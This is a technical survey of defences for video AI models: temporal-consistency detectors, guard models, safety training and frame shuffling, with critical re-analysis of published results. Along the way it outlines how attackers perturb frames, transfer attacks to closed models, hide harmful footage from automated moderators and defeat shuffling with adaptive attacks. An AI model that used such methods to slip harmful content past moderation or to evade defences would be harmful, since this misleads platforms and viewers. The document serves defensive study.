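# Defending video models with checks between frames, guard models and safety training

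## How video models read a video and where a defence can act

A video model is a machine-learning system that takes video as input and returns a label, a score or text. Companies use these models to screen uploads, recognise actions in surveillance and sports footage, and summarise recordings. Attackers can exploit them in two ways. They can change a video's pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice but enough to make the model's output wrong. They can also leave the pixels unchanged and openly show the model harmful material or ask it for help with something harmful. What a defence can catch depends on the type of attack and on where the defence sits along the video's path into the model.

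### From frames to tokens

A video file is a sequence of still images called frames, commonly 24 to 30 per second. The older kind of video model is the action-recognition classifier, which picks one label, such as "playing basketball", from a fixed list. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test bed for 30 of these classifiers, and its pipeline is typical. Software decodes the file, draws one or more short clips from it, and resizes and crops the frames. The classifier then scores every label for each clip, and the software combines those scores into one label for the whole video.

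A video-language model takes frames and text as input and answers in text. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The system first chooses a few frames, evenly spaced in most designs. This step is called frame sampling, and the models the paper describes commonly used 8, 16 or 32 frames. A visual encoder, a network already trained on captioned images, turns each sampled frame into a set of vectors, and a further step merges neighbouring vectors to reduce their number. A projector then maps the result into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model receives the visual input and the user's prompt as one sequence and writes its answer from that.

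Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, condense the visual part into one line:

z = P(E(x))

Here x stands for the frames, E for the encoder, P for the projector (also called a connector) and z for the resulting sequence of vectors. Each vector in z is a visual token.

Video tokens are scarce because they share a fixed context window with the prompt, the earlier conversation and the answer. *Good Memory Has ECC* (Berman and Deng, 2026) calculates how many tokens several open models use. InternVL3.5 cuts a frame of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches and merges every four into one token, so each frame takes 256 tokens and 64 frames take 16,384. Qwen3-VL groups frames in pairs and uses 196 tokens per pair, so 64 frames take 6,272. The default in *Molmo2* (2026) is at most 128 frames at 83 tokens each, or about 10,600 tokens.

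The language model receives only part of the video. Frames that the sampler skipped are missing, and small details may be lost when the system merges tokens. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) reports that even 256 frames lie 14 seconds apart in a one-hour video. A defence that acts after sampling and merging works from the same reduced input, unless it goes back to the video file.

A wrong label shows that an attack on a classifier worked, but success is harder to judge when a model writes free text, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAVALRY-V*. They instead measured how far a model's score fell on a standard set of video questions. Their perturbed videos lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 1.88 to 1.70 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.59 to 1.39, which is a modest loss. Individual errors can still be obvious. In one perturbed video, a model identified a Mercedes-Benz as a Fiat,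 yet it explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly, presumably because that answer came from its training and depended little on the picture.

### A hidden change and an open one

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixels, computed to make a model give a wrong output. In an early video example, from *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) altered a clip of a baby crawling so that an action-recognition network labelled it as someone playing basketball. To a person, the altered frames look the same as the originals. Researchers usually keep changes hard to see by limiting their size. Under the common limit of 8/255, each colour value of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. With this limit and no defence in place, one standard attack succeeded on 93.0% of videos across the classifiers that Plinskiy and colleagues tested.

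Neighbouring frames of ordinary footage resemble each other, and so do a model's outputs on them. A detector can look for perturbations that break this temporal consistency. Wu and colleagues write the condition for the frames as d(xₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≤ δ, where d measures the implausible difference between one frame and the next and δ is the tolerance. Pixel changes that do not follow the motion in the scene can push d above δ, or make the model's output jump between two similar frames.

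Harmful material can also appear openly in an unaltered video. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Evaluation to Defense*, gathered real online videos by searching for the kinds of material that TikTok's and YouTube's safety guidelines cover, and paired them with harmful questions. A model fails when it gives a harmful answer. A consistency detector would correctly find nothing in these videos, because a camera recorded the frames and the pixels move as the objects moved. Knowing that a video hasn't been tampered with doesn't help decide whether the model should answer the question.

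Conversely, a guard that looks for violence or crime has nothing to flag in the altered clip of the crawling baby.

A hard cut from one shot to another also breaks the smoothness between frames, as Wu and colleagues note, so a consistency detector may well flag a harmful video edited together from several shots. It would flag a film trailer too, because it responds to the cuts rather than the content.

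Harm in plain view can be in the request or in the footage itself. A harmful request may arrive as typed text next to the video or as writing inside the picture, and Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*. Cao and colleagues tested harmful footage without a harmful request. They placed it in a corner of every frame of an ordinary video, large enough for a viewer to recognise, and checked whether five video-language models mentioned it in their responses. On average the models left out violent footage in 98% of cases, footage of crime in 87% and pornography in 76%. A platform that relies on such summaries to warn viewers would give no warning when the model leaves the footage out.

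An attacker can also combine the two. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) considers an uploader who inserts an openly violent clip into a harmless video and perturbs the clip so that an automated moderator omits or misdescribes violence that any human viewer would recognise. A platform would benefit from both sorts of defence against this attack.

### Before, beside and inside the model

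The earliest a defence can act is before the video reaches the model, on the file or its frames. Consistency checks operate at this stage. Many of them use optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. Shifting the pixels of one frame along this estimated motion produces a prediction of the next frame, called a pseudo-frame, which the check can compare with the real one. The comparison makes sense only for adjacent frames. If a check received only the frames sampled for the model, several seconds apart, it would mostly measure how much the scene had changed between them.

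Frame filters also act before the video reaches the model. They judge sampled frames as separate images and block the video if they find something harmful. Kang and colleagues propose such a filter as their defence. It can use safety tools already built for still images, but it cannot recognise events that are identifiable only from the order of the frames.

A clip guard is a separate guard model that runs beside the video model and judges several frames together, in order. It can also read the user's question and check the answer before the user receives it. A filter that checked only the text of the question would miss harmless-sounding questions about harmful videos. Across 24 models, *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) found that the attack success rate was 28.1% higher for these questions than for openly harmful ones.

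Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train a video-language model further on examples of harmful and harmless requests, so that it refuses the harmful ones and still answers the rest. Refusals learned from text alone do not transfer reliably to video. In the models that Sun and colleagues tested, adding a video weakened refusals by 34.2% on average. Safety training needs no second model at run time, but it does need access to the weights, which a company that rents a model through an interface may not have. It also cannot make a model respond to frames it never receives, so even the best-trained model will miss a violent scene that falls between two sampled frames.

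### What the attacker knows

Any figure for how well a defence works depends on assumptions about the attacker. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, so they can compute how each pixel influences the output. A black-box attacker has neither. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Pretrain to Pain* that such an attacker either queries the model and learns from its outputs, or computes a perturbation on another model and hopes it also works on the target.

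An attack developed on a public model often works on a closed one too. Lu and colleagues altered videos using only a publicly available image encoder, and the results overturned 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers on an action-recognition task and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. The attack could change pixels by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives some protection, but it is limited.

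An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. In a non-adaptive test, researchers compute the perturbation against the undefended model and switch the defence on only for the final measurement. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate robustness, and their benchmark runs adaptive attacks wherever the defence allows them.

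Attacks also differ in how many frames they change. A dense attack perturbs every frame, and a sparse attack perturbs only a few. On 40-frame clips, Wei and colleagues fooled their network every time by perturbing 8 frames, 91.8% of the time with 4, and 59.7% of the time with a single frame. Perturbing fewer frames required larger changes, and their measure of the average pixel change rose from 0.07 with all 40 frames perturbed to 1.93 with one. Because their network carried a memory from frame to frame, perturbing an early frame could also disrupt how it processed later, clean frames. A sparse attack on a video-language model can fail if the sampler skips the frames that the attacker changed. A detector can compare perturbed frames with clean neighbours in a sparse attack, but not in a dense one.

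### Measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, but researchers count attempts differently for perturbations and harmful requests. For perturbations, Plinskiy and colleagues include only videos that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. For harmful requests, the rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Sun and colleagues instead report a defence success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses or answers harmlessly, with another language model, Qwen-Long, as judge. GPT-4o's defence success rate of 73.0% on their hardest set corresponds to an attack success rate of 27.0%. That figure is not comparable with those from Kang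 and colleagues, whose stricter threshold treats an answer scored 4 as a failed attack.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluating a defence also requires results on harmless material. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless videos that a defence flags or blocks. Over-refusal is when the model itself refuses harmless requests.

Two further measures of a detector are recall, the share of attacked or harmful videos it flags, and precision, the share of flagged videos that are attacked or harmful. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, summarises performance across all thresholds in a single number. It equals the probability that a randomly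 chosen attacked video scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Neither AUC nor the false-alarm rate depends on how common attacks are. Precision does, heavily. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 videos, of which 100 carry a perturbation, and runs a detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 2%:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
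|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, a precision of about 4.5%. In a laboratory test with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean videos, the same detector at the same threshold would produce 950 true alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 98%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% for half the alarms on the platform to be real.

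## Detecting tampering through disagreement between neighbouring frames

A consistency detector assumes that a model gives nearly the same output on neighbouring frames of ordinary footage and that an adversarial perturbation breaks that agreement. It raises a false alarm when the outputs differ on clean footage, and it misses any attack that leaves them consistent.

*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) gives a reason to expect a model's output for a tampered frame to disagree with its output for neighbouring frames. A change too small to see in the pixels can grow through the layers of a deep network until the output is different. Ordinary changes between frames are also small, but they aren't chosen to alter the output. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) describes how attacks also corrupt the motion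 that a model estimates, so a frame shifted along that motion no longer matches the real next frame. Its method uses this mismatch to repair the video rather than to flag tampering.

Neither mechanism prevents an attacker from perturbing neighbouring frames in matching ways, and some newer attacks do so.

### Clean videos that look inconsistent

Model outputs flicker between neighbouring frames even on untouched footage. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (2021) studied this by testing vision models on nearby frames from the same video. Some of those frames differed drastically, for instance because something blocked the object, and human labellers removed such pairs to keep the test fair. A detector on a live platform has no labellers to do this, so it must handle occlusions as well as flicker.

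Cuts between shots also make neighbouring frames disagree, so they can cause false alarms. How many they cause depends on what the detector compares, which differs considerably among the designs below.

Fast motion weakens the assumption more gradually. The farther an object travels between two frames, the harder it is to estimate its optical flow. Dropping frames has much the same effect. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) measured this for a flow-based detector, though one that detects AI-generated video rather than perturbations. At 30 frames per second, average motion was 9.8 pixels per frame and the detector's AUC was 0.81. At 15 frames per second, motion rose to 19.3 pixels per frame and the AUC fell to 0.63. At 10 frames per second, the AUC was 0.60. The AUC of the motion score alone fell from 0.84 to 0.50, the level expected from random guessing.

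The frames sampled for a video-language model are much farther apart still. Thirty-two frames spaced evenly across a five-minute video are nearly ten seconds apart. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* that the flow between such frames does not correspond to any real motion. A flow-based detector therefore has to run before sampling, but it does not have to check every frame. A defender could decode the few frames just before each sampled one and check the flow there.

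### AdvIT: comparing a frame with its prediction

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, compare a model's output on a frame with its output on a prediction of that frame. Suppose the detector is checking frame Xₜ. A flow network estimates the optical flow between Xₜ and an earlier frame, Xₜ₋ᵢ. AdvIT adds random noise to the flow and then uses it to turn the earlier frame into a pseudo-frame:

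X̂ = warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ) + α, Xₜ₋ᵢ)

Here R is the flow network and α is the noise. The protected model then processes both Xₜ and X̂, and the detector measures how well the two outputs agree. The detector repeats this comparison for each of the k frames before Xₜ and flags Xₜ if the agreement is too low.

The noise is meant to hinder attackers who know the defence, since they can't compute in advance the exact pseudo-frame their perturbation has to work on. Xiao and colleagues report that an adaptive attack left the detection rate almost unchanged. The noise also makes the pseudo-frames less accurate. In the segmentation test, raising its standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.2 increased their pixel error from 0.088 to 0.16, but the detector still caught every attack.

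A simpler design would compare the pixels of Xₜ and X̂ without using the model. Xiao and colleagues' error figures suggest that this would not work well. With one earlier frame, the average pixel error was 0.045 in segmentation and 0.069 in object detection, whether that frame was clean or perturbed. The perturbation is too small to stand out from ordinary prediction errors in the pixels, but it shows up once the model has processed the frames.

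How to measure agreement depends on what the model outputs. A segmentation model assigns a label to every pixel, so a detector can compare two label maps pixel by pixel. An object detector outputs boxes, and here AdvIT uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. For each box Bᵢ in the pseudo-frame it finds the best match among the boxes B′ⱼ in the real frame, and then averages over the M boxes in the pseudo-frame:

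c = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ IoU(Bᵢ, B′ⱼ)

If the pseudo-frame has two boxes, and their best matches in the real frame have IoUs of 0.9 and 0.1, then c is their average, 0.5. A low c suggests an attack. The formula does not include class labels, so an attack that turned a "person" into a "dog" without moving the box would not lower c. It also averages only over the pseudo-frame's boxes, so c stays the same if the attacker adds a phantom object to the real frame.

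For action recognition the comparison covers a whole clip. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of network as Wei and colleagues, which outputs a score for every action at every frame. AdvIT replaces all the frames with pseudo-frames, runs the network again, and turns each full set of scores into a probability distribution. It then adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

KL(P ‖ P̂) + KL(P̂ ‖ P)

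This divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The detector gives one result for the whole clip and does not identify the perturbed frames.

In the main tests, the attacker perturbed each frame separately. Across segmentation, pose estimation and object detection, Xiao and colleagues' detector had an AUC of at least 99% when the earlier frames were clean and at least 97% when the attacker had perturbed them too. So the detector can still detect a dense attack, which leaves no clean frame for comparison. This is probably because a perturbation fitted to one frame stops working once the warp and the noise have displaced its pixels.

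A further test varied the size of the perturbation, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The AUC figures were:

| Task | Earlier frames used | Size 2 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 1, 3 or 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pose estimation | 1 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Pose estimation | 3 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Pose estimation | 5 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Object detection | 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
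| Object detection | 3 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Object detection | 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.15% |

Larger perturbations were, unexpectedly, harder to detect. Perhaps a strong perturbation in an earlier frame survives the warp, so the model makes the same mistake on the pseudo-frame and the real one. Using more earlier frames recovered most of the loss in object detection. It also has a drawback on edited video, because with five earlier frames, each of the first five frames after a cut has at least one pseudo-frame built from the previous shot.

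Xiao and colleagues report a running time of about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds and call this real-time detection. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds. If the times are per frame, only the fastest setting could check every frame of a live stream.

AdvIT did much worse in an independent test five years later. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline for their own defence in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*. They gave it three earlier frames and a different flow network, and flagged a video when the average inconsistency over five frames exceeded 1. On 3,911 videos from five newer kinds of attack, AdvIT detected between 9.2% and 31.2%, depending on the attack, the classifier and the dataset. It flagged 3.2% of clean videos from one dataset and 4.1% from the other. Song and colleagues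 attributed the low detection rates to attacks that stay coherent over time. The single fixed threshold may also have contributed, since a lower one would have caught more attacks, though with more false alarms.

On the platform imagined earlier, with 100 perturbed videos among 100,000, even the best of these results would mean about 31 true alarms and 3,200 false ones. The detector also raised the average processing time per video from 6–11 milliseconds to 434–439 milliseconds.

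### Counting frames with odd labels

Jia and colleagues do without optical flow in their detector and add a repair step for the videos it flags. The detector is an action-recognition network that normally carries a memory from frame to frame. They cut the memory links, so that the network labels each frame on its own, and then count the exception frames, whose label differs from both the label before and the label after. The exception index is the share of such frames:

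α = (1/T) Σₙ [f(n−1) ≠ f(n) and f(n+1) ≠ f(n)]

T is the number of frames, f(n) is the label of frame n, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If five frames get the labels archery, archery, golf, archery, archery, the middle frame is an exception. If two frames in a row get the label golf, neither is an exception, because each has a neighbour with the same label.

This makes the index more tolerant of cuts than AdvIT. A clip that switches from archery to golf contains no exception frames if the labels are steady on both sides of the cut. For the same reason, the index does not detect an attack that pushes a run of frames to the same wrong label.

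The method treats a video as clean if its index is below 0.175, as the target of a sparse attack if the index is at least 0.175 but below 0.3, and as the target of a dense attack if it is 0.3 or higher. Jia and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.025, or one frame in 40, which fits the 40-frame clips common in this line of work. On such a clip, the method attributes up to six exception frames to natural flicker, but treats seven to eleven as a sign of a sparse attack and twelve or more as a sign of a dense one.

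To choose the lower threshold, Jia and colleagues describe taking 500 clean videos and making a sparse and a dense attacked version of each, for 1,500 videos in total. They report precision and recall at eight thresholds. At a threshold of 0.075, recall was 95%, so the detector caught 950 of the 1,000 attacked videos. Precision was 58%, so these 950 were 58% of all alarms and about 688 alarms were false. But there were only 500 clean videos to cause false alarms. The same problem appears at the next three thresholds, and rounding is too small to explain it.

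The test set must therefore have had a different make-up from the one described. Equal numbers of clean and attacked videos would be consistent with the figures, and the last column below assumes this:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False alarms implied, out of 500 clean videos | Clean videos flagged, if classes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 58% | 95% | 688 | 69% |
| 0.15 | 63% | 89% | 523 | 52% |
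| 0.175 (chosen) | 68% | 88% | 414 | 41% |
| 0.225 | 70% | 71% | 304 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 62% | 266 | 27% |

Even on the more favourable assumption, the threshold Jia and colleagues chose flags about 41% of clean videos. They chose it because it had the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at 77%. With twice as many attacked videos as clean ones, flagging every video would give an F1 of 80%.

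The upper threshold does little better. Jia and colleagues chose it using 500 sparse and 500 dense attacks. At 0.3, the method identified 75% of the dense attacks with a precision of 58%, which implies that it also mislabelled about 54% of the sparse attacks as dense. Its F1 was 65%, just under the 67% from labelling every attack dense.

After detecting an attack, the method repairs the video according to whether it classifies the attack as sparse or dense. For a sparse attack, it rebuilds the perturbed frames from clean neighbours, much as video compression does. It divides each perturbed frame into patches, finds the most similar patch in the previous frame, and stores only how far the patch moved and the small difference that remains. Rounding off this difference removes much of the perturbation. A dense attack leaves no clean frames to copy from, so the method compresses and reconstructs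 each frame separately using ComDefend, a pair of networks that Jia and others developed for still images.

Each repair worked best on the attack it was meant for. The table gives the share of videos that the classifier labelled correctly. CNN+LSTM is the network with memory, and C3D processes short blocks of frames together:

| Classifier and videos | No defence | Rebuilt from neighbours | Compressed frame by frame |
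|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM, clean | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| CNN+LSTM, sparse attack | 31% | 64% | 55% |
| C3D, clean | 89% | 88% | 81% |
| C3D, dense attack | 59% | 59% | 73% |

Rebuilding frames from their neighbours lowers accuracy on clean videos by only one or two points, so Jia and colleagues argue that there's no need to strictly separate sparse attacks from clean videos. This makes the high false-alarm rate more tolerable, as long as an alarm only sends the video to this repair. A platform that blocked flagged uploads would reject a large share of its harmless videos.

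Jia and colleagues tested the whole system on 500 clean videos, 500 sparse attacks and 500 dense attacks, with every attack chosen to fool the undefended classifier. Accuracy without a defence was 26%, consistent with classifying 78% of the clean videos and none of the attacked ones correctly. Rebuilding every video from neighbouring frames raised accuracy to 41%, and compressing every video frame by frame raised it to 44%. Letting the detector choose the treatment gave 48%, four percentage points more than compressing every video, or 60 more of the 1,500 videos classified correctly. According to *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), the evaluation covered only black-box attacks.

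### PAT: learning from noise

Choosing thresholds as Jia and colleagues did requires examples of attacks. Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, train a detector that needs none and that never runs the model it protects. It works on what they call transition frames. To make one, they average the frames before and after frame Xₜ and subtract Xₜ itself:

Xₜᵗʳ = (Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁)/2 − Xₜ

A static background is the same in all three frames and cancels out, leaving the outline of whatever moved and any perturbation that differs from frame to frame. If an attacker adds a pattern p to a single frame, the transition frame for that frame contains −p against an almost empty background, and the transition frames for its two clean neighbours contain p/2. Thakur and Li assume a reasonable frame rate and small, continuous motion. Without these, real movement also fills the transition frame.

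Thakur and Li then train a small network to tell clean transition frames from copies with random noise added. The noise, which they call a pseudo-perturbation, stands in for a real attack. They draw its standard deviation at random between 0.0001 and 0.05 for every frame, so the network trains on both faint and strong noise. At run time, the detector labels each frame and flags the video if at least three frames are labelled perturbed.

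The first test used UCF-101, a standard collection of 13,320 clips showing 101 human actions, with each clip cut to 40 frames. The sparse attack perturbed 9 of the 40 frames and the dense attack perturbed all of them. PAT detected 92.9% of the sparse attacks and 88.3% of the dense ones. Its AUC was 97.6% for sparse attacks and 94.1% for dense ones. A version trained on real attacks reached 99.8% on dense attacks but only 93.4% on sparse ones, so noise was a good substitute for real attacks in training. On a second collection, of hand gestures filmed by webcam, PAT detected 80.7% of the sparse attacks.

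Training on transition frames and varying the noise level both improved detection. When Thakur and Li trained the network on ordinary frames, it identified perturbed frames correctly only 51% to 52% of the time, close to chance. With transition frames and a fixed noise level of 0.01, accuracy was 80% on the sparse attack and 65% on the dense one. Varying the noise raised both to about 83%. PAT also needs much less computation than AdvIT because it doesn't use optical flow. It took an average of 0.01 seconds per video on a Titan XP, a consumer graphics card.

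Thakur and Li claim an improvement of about 17 points over Jia and colleagues, whose detector they list at an AUC of 77%. But 77% is also the F1 that Jia and colleagues report at their chosen threshold, and their paper shows detection curves without stating an AUC. Thakur and Li may therefore be comparing an AUC with an F1. The gap to AdvIT, at 97%, is only 0.6 points.

The three-frame rule suits short clips better than long videos. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames, and the errors were independent, fewer than 1% of clean 40-frame clips would have three or more flagged frames. At a 5% error rate, 32% would. A clean one-minute video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and at a 1% error rate about 18 would be wrongly flagged, so a platform would have to apply the rule clip by clip. Even then, about 29% of clean one-minute videos would contain at least one flagged clip.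 Errors probably cluster in difficult scenes, which would change these figures but not remove the problem.

A cut disturbs two frames, the last of the old shot and the first of the new one, because both mix pixels from two unrelated pictures. One cut therefore stays below the limit of three. Two cuts in the same clip could exceed it, although a mixture of two shots doesn't look much like the noise the network learned to recognise. UCF-101 consists of short clips of single actions, so it is a poor test for heavily edited video.

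### USAD: testing a set of frames against clean footage

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a batch of images could have come from the same source as a reference batch known to be clean. They designed the method for still images and then tried it on video, treating the frames of a clip as the batch. The method ignores the frames' order, so neighbouring frames play no special role. It therefore assumes that clean frames resemble the reference batch, rather than that clean neighbours agree with each other.

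The method works on features, the numbers that a classifier computes just before its final decision, and it compares the two batches in two ways. Variance discrepancy measures how differently the features spread out:

VD = (V_P − V_Q)²

V_P is the spread in the clean reference, and V_Q is the spread in the batch under test. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures stability by adding small random noise to each image several times, recording how the features vary, and comparing these patterns between the batches. Adversarial images tend to lie close to the boundary between two labels, so noise should change their features differently from those of clean images. USAD combines the two measures, giving less weight to what they have in common.

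To decide how large a difference is suspicious, USAD mixes the two batches, splits the mixture at random many times, and calculates the same measure for each split. If both batches come from the same source, the real split should give a similar result to the random ones. The operator picks a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, in which case USAD raises an alarm when the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the random ones. Unlike AdvIT, Jia and colleagues' detector and PAT, USAD has a mathematical guarantee that the false-alarm rate will not exceed the chosen level if the batch has the same distribution as the reference.

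In a small video test, Zhou and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' sparse attack on 65 UCF-101 videos from the first two classes in alphabetical order (applying eye make-up and archery). They compared 40 frames from an attacked video with 40 clean frames of the same class. USAD detected 53 of the 65 attacks (81.5%) and raised no false alarms when both sets were clean. If they also tested 65 clean pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.5%.

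A platform could not easily reproduce that set-up. To compare a suspicious archery video with clean archery footage, a defender has to know that it shows archery, but the attack is designed to make the classifier mislabel it. A general reference set would avoid this problem, but the test could then flag a clean video of something unusual as different. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts in the data can also trigger the test. This is a particular risk with frames from a single clip, because they resemble one another far more than they resemble frames from other videos.

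Sparse attacks are also harder to detect because clean frames dilute the signal. In image tests with batches of 50 and perturbations of up to 4/255, USAD caught every batch that consisted entirely of adversarial images. It caught only 35% when 80% of the images were clean, which is the same share as in a 40-frame video with 8 frames attacked. Variance discrepancy alone caught 78% in that test, but it was much easier to evade. Against an adaptive attack on batches of 10 images, it caught 19%, compared with 82% for USAD. USAD took between 0.13 and 0.77 seconds to compare two batches of 50, depending on the dataset.

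### Video-language models

There appears to be no published test of AdvIT, Jia and colleagues' detector, PAT or USAD on a video-language model. The closest is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with VideoPure, a defence that tries to clean a video without first checking for tampering. VideoPure adds noise to a clip, then removes the noise with a generative video model, using optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. Zhu and colleagues applied it to 32 frames sampled from each video and passed the result to one of five video-language models.

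The videos contained pornography, violence or crime that the models had missed without a defence. After VideoPure, the models recognised the material in 3.4% of cases. Ten defences built for still images averaged 4.2%. Zhu and colleagues attribute VideoPure's result to the spacing of the sampled frames, which left it without real motion to work with. That is probably only part of the explanation, because VideoPure removes pixel perturbations and these videos had few to remove. The attacks instead hid openly harmful footage by getting the sampler to skip it or by placing it where the model would lose track of it. The experiment is good evidence that flow-based defences should not run on sampled frames, but it does not show how well they would detect a perturbation in the full file.

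The detectors would take different amounts of work to adapt to video-language models. PAT needs only pixels, so it could run unchanged on the decoded file. Jia and colleagues' index needs one label per frame, which a model that writes free text does not supply. AdvIT needs a way to measure agreement between two outputs, and two descriptions of the same frame can use different words even without tampering. A defender could instead compare the visual encoder's vectors for the real frame and the pseudo-frame, which would also avoid running the language model on every pseudo-frame. But these vectors also change with lighting, viewpoint and movement, so the defender would have to measure how much they vary across ordinary neighbouring frames before setting a threshold.

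## Weakening a perturbation by changing the order or timing of frames

A disruption defence slightly alters every incoming video to try to spoil any perturbation while keeping the content recognisable, then runs the model as usual. Unlike a detector, it does not decide whether someone has tampered with the video, so it needs no threshold and blocks no harmless uploads. However, it can lower accuracy on clean videos, and the operator never learns that an attack took place. Jia and colleagues' repair step runs only after a detector raises an alarm, whereas the defences below run on every video.

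### Shuffling the frames

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, disrupt perturbations by rearranging frames. They tested four action-recognition classifiers, I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D, on 1,900 videos from Kinetics-400, a large collection of human action videos. They used only videos that all four classifiers labelled correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defence is 100%.

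The classifiers needed little motion to recognize actions. When Hwang and colleagues replaced every frame of a clip with a copy of one frame, accuracy was 62% to 69%. Shuffling all the frames reduced accuracy less. Objects and backgrounds often reveal the action. For example, a clip of a person on a horse at a farm probably shows riding. To test this explanation, they trained a network on toy videos in which only the direction of movement identified the class. Shuffling all eight frames cut its accuracy to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

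Perturbations depend much more on their position in the clip. Classifiers labelled attacked videos correctly at most 8.3% of the time, but when Hwang and colleagues again filled each clip with copies of a single frame, accuracy rose to between 46% and 61%. Each copy still carried the perturbation computed for that frame, but nearly all the copies were now at a different position from the one the perturbation was computed for.

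The defence builds a new clip block by block. At position t, it picks a random starting frame at most h₁ positions away from t, but never t itself, and copies h₂ consecutive frames from there. It then moves forward h₂ positions and repeats. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, the new clip might begin with frames 4, 5, 5, 6, 2, 3, so some frames appear twice and others drop out. The classifier processes ten clips made this way and the defence combines the results, although a single clip did almost as well.

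The table gives accuracy under a dense attack limited to 4/255:

| Classifier | Clean, shuffled | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, shuffled | Shuffled, attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

Hwang and colleagues chose h₁ and h₂ separately for each classifier using this attack, and apparently the same videos, so the figures in the third column probably make the defence look somewhat better than it is. X3D gains least because a perturbation computed for one of its frames often works on other frames too, so moving the perturbation weakens it less.

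In the last column, the attacker computed a perturbation that works on average over many random orders, which cancelled the defence completely. Shuffling held up better against an informed attacker who perturbed only one frame. Accuracy stayed between 82% and 97% on three classifiers but was 16.9% on X3D.

### Questions about order

A video-language model may not need the order of the frames to label an action, but it also has to answer questions that depend on that order, such as "what happened first?"

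On many standard tests, these models also lose little accuracy when the frames are out of order. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) tested one model on eight sets of video questions with the frames forward, shuffled and reversed. The model's accuracy barely changed on several of the sets. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) compared true and shuffled order in four open models, before and after extra training. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the 95% interval for the advantage of true order included zero. One of the test sets had only 105 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Sadhu and Cooper also point out that the content of frames can reveal their order, since a glass is whole before it is broken.

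For classifiers too, tolerance of shuffling depends on the task. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling left Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset of emotional expressions almost unchanged, at 0.554 compared with 0.551. Specialised image-only classifiers did far worse on shuffled frames. Hwang and colleagues' result may therefore depend heavily on their use of Kinetics-400, where a single frame is often enough.

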